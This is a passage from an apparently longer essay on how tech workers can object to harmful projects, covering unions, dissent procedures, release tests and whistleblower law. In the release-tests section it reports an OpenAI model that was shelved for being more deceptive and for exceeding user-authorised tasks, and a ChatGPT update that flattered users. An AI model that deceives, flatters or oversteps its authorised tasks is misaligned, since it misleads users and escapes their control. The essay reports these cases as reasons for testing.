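Staff with a recognised union can keep bargaining after the company responds, whereas an open letter ends with the response. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, to jointly represent them. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described this as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. The staff wanted Google to restore its pledge against weapons and surveillance tools and to create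 an independent ethics body. According to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, they also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to projects.

Months of meetings produced no agreement. On 12 November, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would be binding on Google. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, and reported on 1 December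 that the vote had not yet taken place. As of early December 2026, DeepMind's staff had neither a recognised union nor an agreed right to opt out.

Even if staff win the ballot, Google could decline to discuss their moral objections, because compulsory recognition in Britain normally obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The staff would then depend on whatever pressure a well-supported union could apply. Other changes may help them recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, look for members in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Some DeepMind employees are also contesting clauses that could keep them quiet after they leave, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026).

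A right to opt out would mainly make refusing less risky. If it cut the junior engineer's chance of dismissal in the earlier example from 20% to 5%, her expected cost would fall from $40,000 to $10,000. Her manager could still give her dull projects or a poor review and claim it was unrelated to her refusal, so there is good reason to have a union check how the right works in practice.

Whether the right would stop harmful features depends on how many engineers are needed to build them. Suppose it raised each engineer's chance of refusing from 10% to 50%, which is very optimistic. For the retailer's tracker, which took four engineers, the chance of at least one refusal would rise from about 34% to about 94%. But if any one of eight engineers could build a feature, the chance that all eight would refuse would still be only 0.4%. In that case, the right would let objectors follow their conscience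 but would not help users.

An opt-out could also hide dissent. If an engineer can decline a task on a form and get another, she avoids an argument, but her teammates never see her refuse. The Palermo results suggest that they would need to see her refuse, and preferably hear her reasons, to be influenced by it. A company or union that wants opt-outs to influence decisions could let objectors choose to tell their team, and publish how many people had declined each project. Publishing only the numbers would probably achieve less, since students who only heard about dissenters behaved almost as if there had been none.

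### The employers' case for limits

Employers have reasonable grounds for limiting protest at work. After the 2024 sit-ins, Google said protesters had occupied offices and kept colleagues from doing their jobs. Pichai told staff the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Colleagues who support a contract, or who would rather not discuss it, also have to work there. The British engineer's question about whether their pay was worth it must have felt like an accusation to some recipients.

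Protesters may not speak for their colleagues either. Even a thousand signatures came from only about one in 200 Google employees. Many of the others may have agreed without signing, but some surely wanted the company to help their country's armed forces, and a letter doesn't show how many held each view. A ballot would count employees on both sides, at least on whether to form a union.

Customers need to know that a supplier will finish what it starts. The Pentagon officials who hesitated over Google in March worried that it might withdraw again. A hospital would have the same worry about a company whose staff could halt maintenance of its software. Executives also answer to shareholders for contracts worth billions, and to governments that may punish a refusal, while an engineer who signs a letter faces few of these consequences.

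These arguments justify stopping people who occupy an office or pester their colleagues, but not hiding a contract from the staff whose work it depends on, and they are weak grounds for punishing an engineer who openly declines one task. Google says it wouldn't dismiss anyone for expressing an opinion. An employee who has seen colleagues fired after a protest may doubt that, even if all of them broke a rule, because it is hard to tell from a distance which part of the protest got them fired. A company that wants to hear objections without disruption has to show its staff a safer way to raise them, and has to answer when they do. Turner raised his objections politely through his framework and got no assessment, which gives the next objector at DeepMind less reason to do the same.

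## Ways to object inside the company, and what makes them work

A proper internal channel would have given someone at Google DeepMind a duty to answer Alex Turner. His objection reached the chief executive, but most never get that far. In 2019, the polling firm Ipsos MORI asked about 1,000 British technology workers whether they had seen decisions about a technology that could have bad consequences for people or society, and 28% had. According to *A Review of How Whistleblowing is Studied in Software Engineering* (Hunt and Ferrario, 2022), 51% of those 287 people raised the matter with a colleague, 47% with a manager or the personnel department, and 29% with an outside body. 10% did nothing, and 18% left the company.

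More than half of these workers never took their concern to a manager or the personnel department, the people inside the company best placed to act on it. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because they cover workers who saw a bad decision, whether or not they were told to carry it out.

### What happens to a concern

Suppose the engineer who wrote the retailer's nightly database copy discovers that the "partner" receiving it is an advertising broker. If the company has a working channel, she sends her findings to a named person who doesn't report to the manager behind the tracker. That person keeps her name confidential and gives her a date for a reply. Someone who understands the code and has nothing to gain from the tracker then reads all four tickets alongside the privacy notice. The engineer gets a written decision with reasons, and if she thinks it is wrong, she can appeal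 to someone outside her chain of command, such as a board member.

Each of these steps can fail. *Whistleblowing in Software Engineering*, Hunt's 2024 doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, examines three cases in which they did. Hunt looked for experienced engineers who had been involved in harmful projects, so her cases can't show how often these steps work. Each case also depends mainly on one person's memory. Hunt compared the accounts with public records where she could, but she disguised the companies, so the accounts are hard for anyone else to check.

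Engineers usually take a concern to their own manager, who is often the wrong person to raise it with. Before the Volkswagen scandal, managers at another carmaker wanted engine software that would recognise an emissions test and change the fuel settings. All four developers on the team refused to write it, but they gave in when their manager told them they would otherwise lose their jobs. Nine engineers at Google won a delay by refusing together, but these four had no one to turn to once their manager threatened them. The developer Hunt interviewed was 18 months out of university, knew of no regulator to approach and saw no way to report anonymously.

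The four tried to leave evidence. They called the feature "emissions test detection" in the code, and when management objected to that name in the design documents, the four renamed it after the engineer who had asked for it. Nobody outside the company was likely to read those documents, and the car went on sale.

Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small team. If only one engineer wrote the nightly copy, her manager will guess who complained about it, even if the recipient keeps her name secret. An anonymous report has the same weakness, and can also prevent the investigator from asking further questions. Secrecy worked better in another of Hunt's cases, at a company of fewer than 50 people that made hospital ventilators. An office junior told an experienced software engineer about a fraud, and the engineer raised it and never revealed the source.

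The fraud involved test results for new ventilators. A foreign distributor had complained that the machines were failing the checks it ran before installing them. According to the engineer, the engineering manager held a meeting to work out which tests the machines would pass, then rewrote the test report and backdated it by about six months. The engineer took the signed report from the manager's office and phoned the company's standards officer, who asked for it back. The engineer suspected that the officer was involved and gave the report to the British medical regulator instead.

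Two days after the engineer took the report, the company called them to a probation interview and asked what they knew about it. The engineer told the manager he was incompetent and dishonest, and the company dismissed them. The insults gave the company another reason for the dismissal, but its questions were about the report. An investigation can't be trusted if the people under suspicion control the evidence, or if the investigator works for them. The company later replaced the engineering manager and dismissed a test engineer who had been signing the forms without doing the tests.

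The same engineer had already tried a more conventional objection. The manager wanted to run a new ventilator on a version of Windows whose licence excluded uses where a malfunction could injure someone. A professional body advised the engineer to make the concern widely known inside the company, so the engineer emailed all the directors. The reply came from the manager whose decision was in dispute. He said he had checked and it was fine to proceed, and afterwards he kept the engineer out of the discussions.

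In the third case, managers suppressed an answer they didn't like. Around 1988, a quality assurance team was checking the software meant to shut down a proposed British nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, but the team could find valid evidence only for a limit of once in 1,000. Managers told the team to delete its report, and any sign that it had existed, from the files that nuclear inspectors could read.

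Someone inside the company told a professional body. Its representative raised the software's safety at a public inquiry but didn't mention the report, to protect the source. The builders' lawyers sent a letter of complaint, and someone later told the representative that their company would never get work in the nuclear industry. But the builders eventually had to analyse the code much more rigorously. Appealing outside the chain of command worked, but the appeal also had to go outside the company, because the managers had closed the ordinary route to the inspectors.

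Even an honest channel can be too slow. If the tracker goes live on Friday and the engineer gets her answer three months later, the broker already has three months of customers' movements. A channel for objections to software therefore needs either a deadline for answering that falls before the release or the power to delay the release until the engineer has an answer.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of dissent procedures at the US nuclear regulator, points out that a sound objection improves a decision only if the person who holds it raises it and the process then reaches the right conclusion. The two chances multiply, so if half of the engineers with a sound objection use the channel and 60% of their objections are upheld, 30% of the mistakes are corrected. If 90% were upheld, 45% would be corrected. A better record should also persuade more people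 to come forward, and if 70% did so, 63% would be corrected. Conversely, engineers who see colleagues' sound objections rejected will stop raising their own.

### Whether channels reduce harm

The best data on internal channels come from hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, all handled by one hotline provider. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits.

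The differences were modest in the short run. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. (One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five-sixths of the others do.) Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

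These results count against the worry that a busy hotline simply means more wrongdoing, since more wrongdoing should lead to more lawsuits. But they don't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage staff to report problems and break fewer laws. The draft's findings fit this, since the companies that used their hotlines most tended to be more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed. Stubben and Welch allowed for related differences between companies, but nobody can measure everything that good managers do. Listed American companies have had to run such a system since 2002, so the companies in the study differed mainly in how actively they used it, which good managers would influence.

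Also, only some of the reports in the study resemble concerns an engineer would raise. Over half (54.9%) were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while 15.7% were about illegal or unethical business practices, which might include complaints about a product that harms its users. But stopping a lawful product would rarely prevent a fine or a lawsuit, so a hotline that stopped many harmful but lawful products might look no better in these data than one that stopped none.

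Research on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being humiliated or punished, is just as hard to interpret. Amy Edmondson, who popularized the term, found in a 1996 study of eight hospital wards that the ones with better leadership recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. The sample was small, and the leaders who made nurses comfortable may have differed in other ways too. Still, her result is a good reason not to judge managers by how few concerns they receive, because a manager whose bonus depends on a low number can get one by frightening people.

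### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has one of the best-documented dissent procedures. Its staff can formally disagree by filing a non-concurrence against a draft document or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted.

A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out how the second procedure worked until this year. A programme manager in the enforcement office received the objection and helped assign it to the head of an office or region. A panel of employees who knew the subject reviewed the objection, and the objector had a say in who sat on the panel. The head then made a decision and explained it in writing. The target for this was 135 business days, or 27 weeks. The objector could appeal to the agency's top operations official or to the commissioners themselves,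 which was supposed to take another 77 business days. The objector kept the right to go to the inspector general or to Congress throughout.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) counted only 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, among thousands of decisions. It had ruled on 24 of them but didn't say how often the objector won. It also surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, and their answers were much less positive than those of the nine.

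| Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|
| All staff, in a survey the NRC reported in 2014 | 15% would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion; 18% worried that it could affect their careers, and 46% were unsure |
| Nine people who had filed one (NRC) | All nine said managers heard their views; seven said managers fully considered them; six had received an award |
| People who had filed non-concurrences (Government Executive) | 32% said their views were fully considered; 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% exclusion from work activities and 25% being passed over for promotion |

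Neither group of objectors is a reliable guide. The first survey missed anyone who filed an opinion, had a terrible time and left the agency. In the second, 75%, 63% and 25% match six, five and two people out of eight, so they may describe only a handful of objectors who had already said they suffered consequences. The 32% must come from a larger group, and it is more worrying because a procedure designed to get people a full hearing should do better than one in three.

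Fear of reprisal at the NRC was far more common than known reprisals. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal study obtained through a freedom of information request. In a 2015 survey of the whole staff, only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Yet inquiries made for the study to several offices and the staff union found that perhaps five people had reported reprisals in three years. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the survey figures are the agency's own. Some reprisals surely went unreported, and a single story about a ruined career can probably deter many people who never met its subject.

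The fear had lasted for decades. A 2000 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General recorded that the agency had reviewed the programme in 1987, 1989 and 1994, and that staff still feared reprisals each time. Careful rules and repeated reviews evidently aren't enough to make people feel safe.

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures for the 2018 review. The agency's records confirmed the complaints about slowness but had no data to test the others. Harrison recommended appointing an ombudsman to help settle disputes informally, as NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer had done. The Food and Drug Administration had also improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible to staff. This fits the Palermo experiment, where students who saw others refuse were far more likely to refuse themselves.

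Many of the people Harrison interviewed said they would keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal reply. That is a respectable reason for an employer to have such procedures, but an engineer who wants to protect a product's users needs objections to change some decisions.

The agency has now made both procedures much faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that since March the agency has aimed to settle differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days and non-concurrences in 11 to 15, depending on the issue's importance to safety. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days, compared with 59 under the old system.

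The agency's operations chief said that many past objections had little bearing on safety and that the reviews would be just as thorough. Two trials are too few to establish that, and neither involved a differing professional opinion, the procedure whose timetable was cut more. The change also came from a law and a presidential order aimed at making licensing more efficient, so objectors may suspect that the agency mainly wants them out of the way. A software company should still copy the speed, because a new feature can reach every customer within a few weeks of being suggested, when a panel on the old timetable would still have had five months left.

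### NASA's route to the top

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says the agency created its dissent procedure because, in notable cases, dissenting views had never reached the right decision-makers. An engineer can now declare a Formal Dissent if she thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for senior managers to review promptly. The dissent can rise level by level to the Administrator, who runs the agency, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

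The best feature of this design is that NASA's technical authorities for engineering, safety and health handle dissent on its way up. Their role is separate from that of the managers responsible for a programme's budget and schedule, so an engineer who thinks a part is unsafe can take her dissent to someone who won't be blamed if the launch is late. At the ventilator company, by contrast, the engineering manager answered the objection to his own plan. NASA also runs a separate safety reporting system, by post or online, for people who fear reprisal or whose local managers have done nothing.

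We have much less evidence about the results of NASA's procedure than about the nuclear regulator's. Harrison notes that when consultants compared several organisations' procedures in 2013, they found that NASA measured how well its own worked only through questions in safety culture surveys.

The investigation into Starliner, the Boeing spacecraft that carried astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024 on a badly flawed test flight, suggests that an official procedure for dissent can exist alongside a hostile workplace. Witnesses described yelling in meetings and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I’ve been in", according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware,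 as Scientific American also reported. An engineer whose colleagues shout at her in a meeting may reasonably doubt that a formal dissent would go any better.

The procedure may have worked many times on other missions, which nobody investigated because nothing went wrong, so one bad programme doesn't prove that it is useless. But staff judge a channel partly by what happens in ordinary meetings, long before anyone fills in a form.

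### What AI companies have disclosed

Outsiders have had much less information about whistleblowing policies at the leading AI companies. In July 2025, the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, covered seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after press reports about clauses that stopped people from criticising the company. Outsiders could not fully check which concerns the other six companies' policies covered, who received those concerns, or how the companies protected people who raised them.

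In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic publicly promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and to protect them from retaliation. It also promised to create a route to the board for reports about that officer's conduct. Such a route would have solved the problem at the ventilator company, where the engineer had reason to distrust the officer who should have handled the complaint. But the promises covered only breaches of the policy. A researcher who thought a product would hurt its users without breaking the policy needed some other route.

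The scope of an objection procedure matters a great deal in this industry because many disputes are about lawful work. Turner objected to a contract that Google was free to sign, so the staff of a misconduct hotline could have correctly told him that he hadn't reported any misconduct. The nuclear regulator's procedure is more useful here because it covers disagreements about technical, legal and policy positions, even when no one has broken a rule. Harrison found that senior managers there firmly opposed narrowing it.

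AI companies could publish as much about their own procedures as the nuclear regulator does without revealing secrets. A job applicant would learn a lot from how many concerns a company received last year, how long it typically took to answer them, and how many changed a decision. The companies would have to explain that a high number of concerns can be a good sign, because otherwise the company with the most honest staff would look the worst.

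### A right to move to other work

A standing right to reassignment helps engineers who don't want to argue. The company promises in advance that anyone may decline certain kinds of work, such as weapons or surveillance, and move to another project on the same pay. An engineer can then leave a project without having to convince her manager that it is wrong or get him to admit it. Some versions of Milgram's experiment similarly let participants stop without confronting the experimenter.

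Whether engineers dare to use this right depends on its details. A request should go to someone other than the manager who needs the work done, since that manager has the most reason to refuse or resent it. The promise has to cover bonuses and unvested shares as well as salary. The company could also compare the performance reviews of people who had used the right with their earlier ones, to find patterns of retaliation that no single engineer could prove.

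Small companies would struggle to offer a right to reassignment. The engineer who put Windows into the new ventilator told his colleague that he couldn't afford to lose his job after a costly divorce. That right might have helped him, but a company with fewer than 50 people may have had no other work for someone with his skills.

Reassigning an objector can also help an employer carry on with a project. In one of Hunt's shorter stories, a safety engineer refused to sign off a public transport system because nobody could show that it met the industry's safety standards. The company moved the engineer to other projects, found another expert who would sign, and delivered the system unchanged. The engineer eventually left.

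A company that wanted its reassignment right to protect users as well could attach a review to it. For example, if two people declined the same task within a few months, someone independent of the project would have to review the task and publish an answer to staff. The objectors wouldn't need to speak out publicly, but they would have to give their reasons, at least confidentially, so that the reviewer knew what to look into. Some engineers might decline work just to trigger a review, but spending a little time on a harmless project is better than missing a harmful one.

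### Tests that stop a release

A release test can also spare people the confrontation. The company decides in advance what a product must achieve, and holds it back if it fails. Anyone who wants to launch a failing product then has to argue for an exception and take responsibility for it, whereas without a test, an engineer who objects usually has to persuade an executive to stop a launch that everyone expects.

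Two decisions at OpenAI illustrate the difference. In April 2025, its experts felt that a ChatGPT update was slightly off, but the company treated their unease only as advice and released a model that flattered its users. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

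As far as anyone has said publicly, no engineer had to risk their job to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The staff who ran the tests could report a result, which is much easier than accusing a colleague of recklessness. Executives may still have made the final decision, so this doesn't prove that a failed test would stop a model they badly wanted to sell. But OpenAI did shelve a flagship model a few weeks before its planned release, which is expensive.

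A release test offers little protection if the people who control it are willing to manipulate it. When the ventilator company's machine failed a test, its engineering manager asked which tests it would pass. The reactor project's managers told the team testing the safety software to delete its result. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect official tests, so the cars passed every one. To prevent this, a company can set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, send the results directly to someone outside the project, and record who approved any later change to the test. If the ventilator company had automatically sent each original report to the distributor, the backdated version would not have deceived anyone.

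Tests are also better at finding accidents than deliberate harm. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it did things that OpenAI didn't want. The retailer's tracker does what the retailer wants, so it would pass any test of whether it works. Only a test written to protect customers would catch it, such as one that blocks a release if location data goes to any company that the privacy notice doesn't name. Such a test would have stopped the nightly copy without anyone having to object, but someone would first have had to persuade the retailer to adopt it, which is easiest before a tracker is built.

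## What the law protects, and what it leaves out

Legal protection for an engineer whose company ignores her objection depends on what she did about the feature and what was wrong with it. Many statutes protect employees who report a practice, but fewer protect those who refuse to take part in it. Nearly all apply only when the practice breaks a law or endangers health or safety, so they leave out many features that are harmful but lawful, such as the three screens of offers.

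### Refusing unlawful work

Under at-will employment, an American employer can dismiss an engineer for refusing to build a feature, even if her refusal was reasonable and did no damage. To challenge the dismissal, she has to find a law that forbids firing her for that reason.

Courts in most states have created one such rule, the public-policy exception, which bars an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), a salesman said that an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. California's supreme court let him sue, because an employer can't require employees to commit a crime to keep their jobs.

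The exception is much less useful to someone who objects that a product is dangerous. In *Geary v. United States Steel* (1974), a salesman warned his superiors that a new steel pipe was unsafe, and went to a vice-president when they told him to sell it anyway. The company withdrew the pipe as a result, but fired him. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that he had no claim.

Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at a drug company, refused to work on a diarrhoea medicine for children because it contained so much saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after what she considered a demotion. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's supreme court recognised the public-policy exception but decided it didn't cover her, because no clear policy forbade the research and regulators would have had to approve any trial on people.

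California's Labor Code also protects the right to refuse. Section 1102.5(c), reproduced by FindLaw, bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a statute or regulation. The clause on reporting protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a law has been broken, but the clause on refusing doesn't contain those words. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), an appeals court held that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would have broken the law.

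An engineer who honestly but mistakenly believes a task is illegal may therefore win her case if she reported the task but lose if she refused to do it. She can reduce this risk by telling her manager in writing which law she thinks the task would break, since the statute also protects reports to a superior.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court considered the case of an employee who had both refused an instruction and reported it. Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had ordered, so that the shop would have to sell it cheaply and the manufacturer wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. The company eventually stopped the practice but left him under the same supervisor, and later fired him, citing poor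 performance. The court ruled that an employee in this position only has to show that his whistleblowing contributed to his dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

California also protects employees whom an employer wrongly believes to be whistleblowers, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, guidance for the state's employers. That could help on a small team, where a manager may guess wrong about who complained. Employers may not punish someone for whistleblowing in an earlier job either, according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice from a California university.

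New York's courts have declined to create a general public-policy exception, but a state statute goes further than California's in protecting refusal. Section 740 of the Labor Law, set out in New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that she reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Refusing to build a dangerous feature can therefore be protected even if the feature is lawful. An engineer who refuses to rush out a hospital update because it would endanger patients should have a good case, but one who refuses to add three screens of offers probably has no case.

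Section 740 also covers former employees and independent contractors. It counts a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation, which matters to engineers on work visas. An employee has two years to sue and can recover her job, lost pay and legal costs, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious.

Even a good legal claim removes only part of the risk of refusing. If the junior engineer in the earlier example had a 50% chance of recovering the $150,000 in pay and shares she would lose if dismissed, her expected cost of refusing would fall from $40,000 to $25,000, which is still two and a half months' pay. That figure leaves out her legal fees and the wait for a judgment, and a court can't easily compensate her for having to leave the country.

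### Refusing on grounds of conscience

German law can protect an employee who refuses lawful work. In the best-known case, researchers at a drug company refused to help develop an anti-nausea compound. The compound showed promise for cancer patients, but the company had also considered its use for soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear war. *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989* (Kort, 1990) discusses the Federal Labour Court's ruling of 24 May 1989 in this case as a matter of conscience and protection against dismissal.

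A German employer may decide what work an employee does within the terms of the contract, but must weigh both sides' interests. If an employee explains that a specific task causes a serious conflict of conscience, the employer must take that into account. Judges may examine whether the conflict is genuine, but not whether the employee's beliefs are right. If the conflict outweighs the employer's interest, the employee doesn't have to follow the instruction, and refusing isn't misconduct. The Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's federal labour court, applied these principles in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), which concerned a Muslim shop assistant who refused to stock shelves with alcohol.

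The shop assistant can still lose his job, because the court held that an employer may dismiss an employee whom it can't reasonably give other work. It sent his case back to a lower court to find out whether the store had any. He had suggested working with fruit and vegetables or household goods, or collecting trolleys. An employee who knew when he signed the contract that his beliefs would prevent him from doing any of the work generally can't rely on them later. GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal*, a German law firm's summary of the case, stresses that refusing contractual work on religious grounds may justify dismissal.

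An engineer at a large German software company who refuses to work on weapons therefore has a reasonable claim to another project. Her claim would be weaker at a small firm that makes only weapons software, particularly if she knew that when she joined. She also can't count on judges to put her conscience first. On 20 May 2026, the Munich Labour Court ruled against a driver who had refused to drive a tram covered in advertising for the German army. The World Socialist Web Site's *German court tramples on freedom of conscience to protect military advertising* (2026), a hostile account from a partisan outlet, reports that the court gave more weight to the transport company's freedom to run its business.

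The nearest American equivalent is a federal law that requires employers to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would impose substantial costs on the business. The Supreme Court made this test harder for employers to meet in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Federal guidelines treat moral convictions as religious if people hold them with the strength of traditional religious views, so a committed pacifist might qualify, but someone who simply thinks a particular contract is a mistake probably wouldn't.

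Religious objectors who quit may also have a claim to unemployment benefits. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness quit after his factory moved him to a department that made tank turrets, and Indiana refused him benefits. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated his religious freedom. Such benefits don't protect an objector's job, but they replace some of the income lost by quitting.

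### Reporting a concern

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover, and some exclude most engineers. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, listed in this table, is still a bill.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | What the law offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff of the largest AI developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Legal fees and a court order against retaliation |
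| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of law | The company or a government body | Damages, legal fees and penalties |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, then usually a public body | The job back, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
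| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Remedies that each country sets, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health, safety or the environment | The employer or a regulator, and in limited cases others | Compensation without a cap |
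| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | The company, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress | The job back and double back pay |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

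Only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can use SB 53's new protection. This clearly includes a safety tester who finds that a model can help design a pathogen, but it may not include an engineer who notices the same thing while making the model faster. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The title seems too harsh, because SB 53 leaves the older protection in Section 1102.5 intact for everyone else.

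SB 53 also made the older protection in Section 1102.5 more useful by requiring AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If such a company skips a safety test that its framework requires, it breaks the law, so any employee who reports this can rely on Section 1102.5. The company can rewrite the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

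These large developers must also let covered staff report dangers anonymously. Anyone who reports gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's directors see the reports every quarter, except for any director a report accuses. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) is largely critical of the law but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel. The law does not require the company to delay a release while it investigates.

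SB 53 puts the same burden of proof on employers as the court did in the paint case. This matters because it is hard for outsiders to tell why someone was dismissed after raising an objection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. SB 53's burden of proof suits a dispute like this, but harm to children from a chatbot wouldn't normally meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

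New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates much the same companies but has no whistleblower section. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version the governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 removed that protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment. Section 740 still protects AI engineers in New York who report specific dangers to the public, whether or not they are safety staff.

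In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. To be protected, an engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that what she reports is true. If her employer penalises her after she reports, it has to prove that it acted for other reasons. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and respond within three months, but she may go straight to a public authority. The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, which may help against features designed to get around the law. The directive doesn't create a right to refuse work, and the AI Act excludes systems built solely for military use.

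British law protects a worker's disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A danger to anyone's health or safety is enough, even if nobody has broken a law. But the protection doesn't necessarily cover how she got the evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher had hacked into his school's new computer system to show that it was insecure, and then told the headmaster. The Court of Appeal accepted that the school had disciplined him for the hacking rather than for what he revealed. An engineer who copies a customer database to prove that her employer is selling it could similarly be disciplined for the copying.

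The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give American AI workers a federal right to report. The bill was introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 and referred to a committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). An unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no progress after that day, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposal in August 2026.

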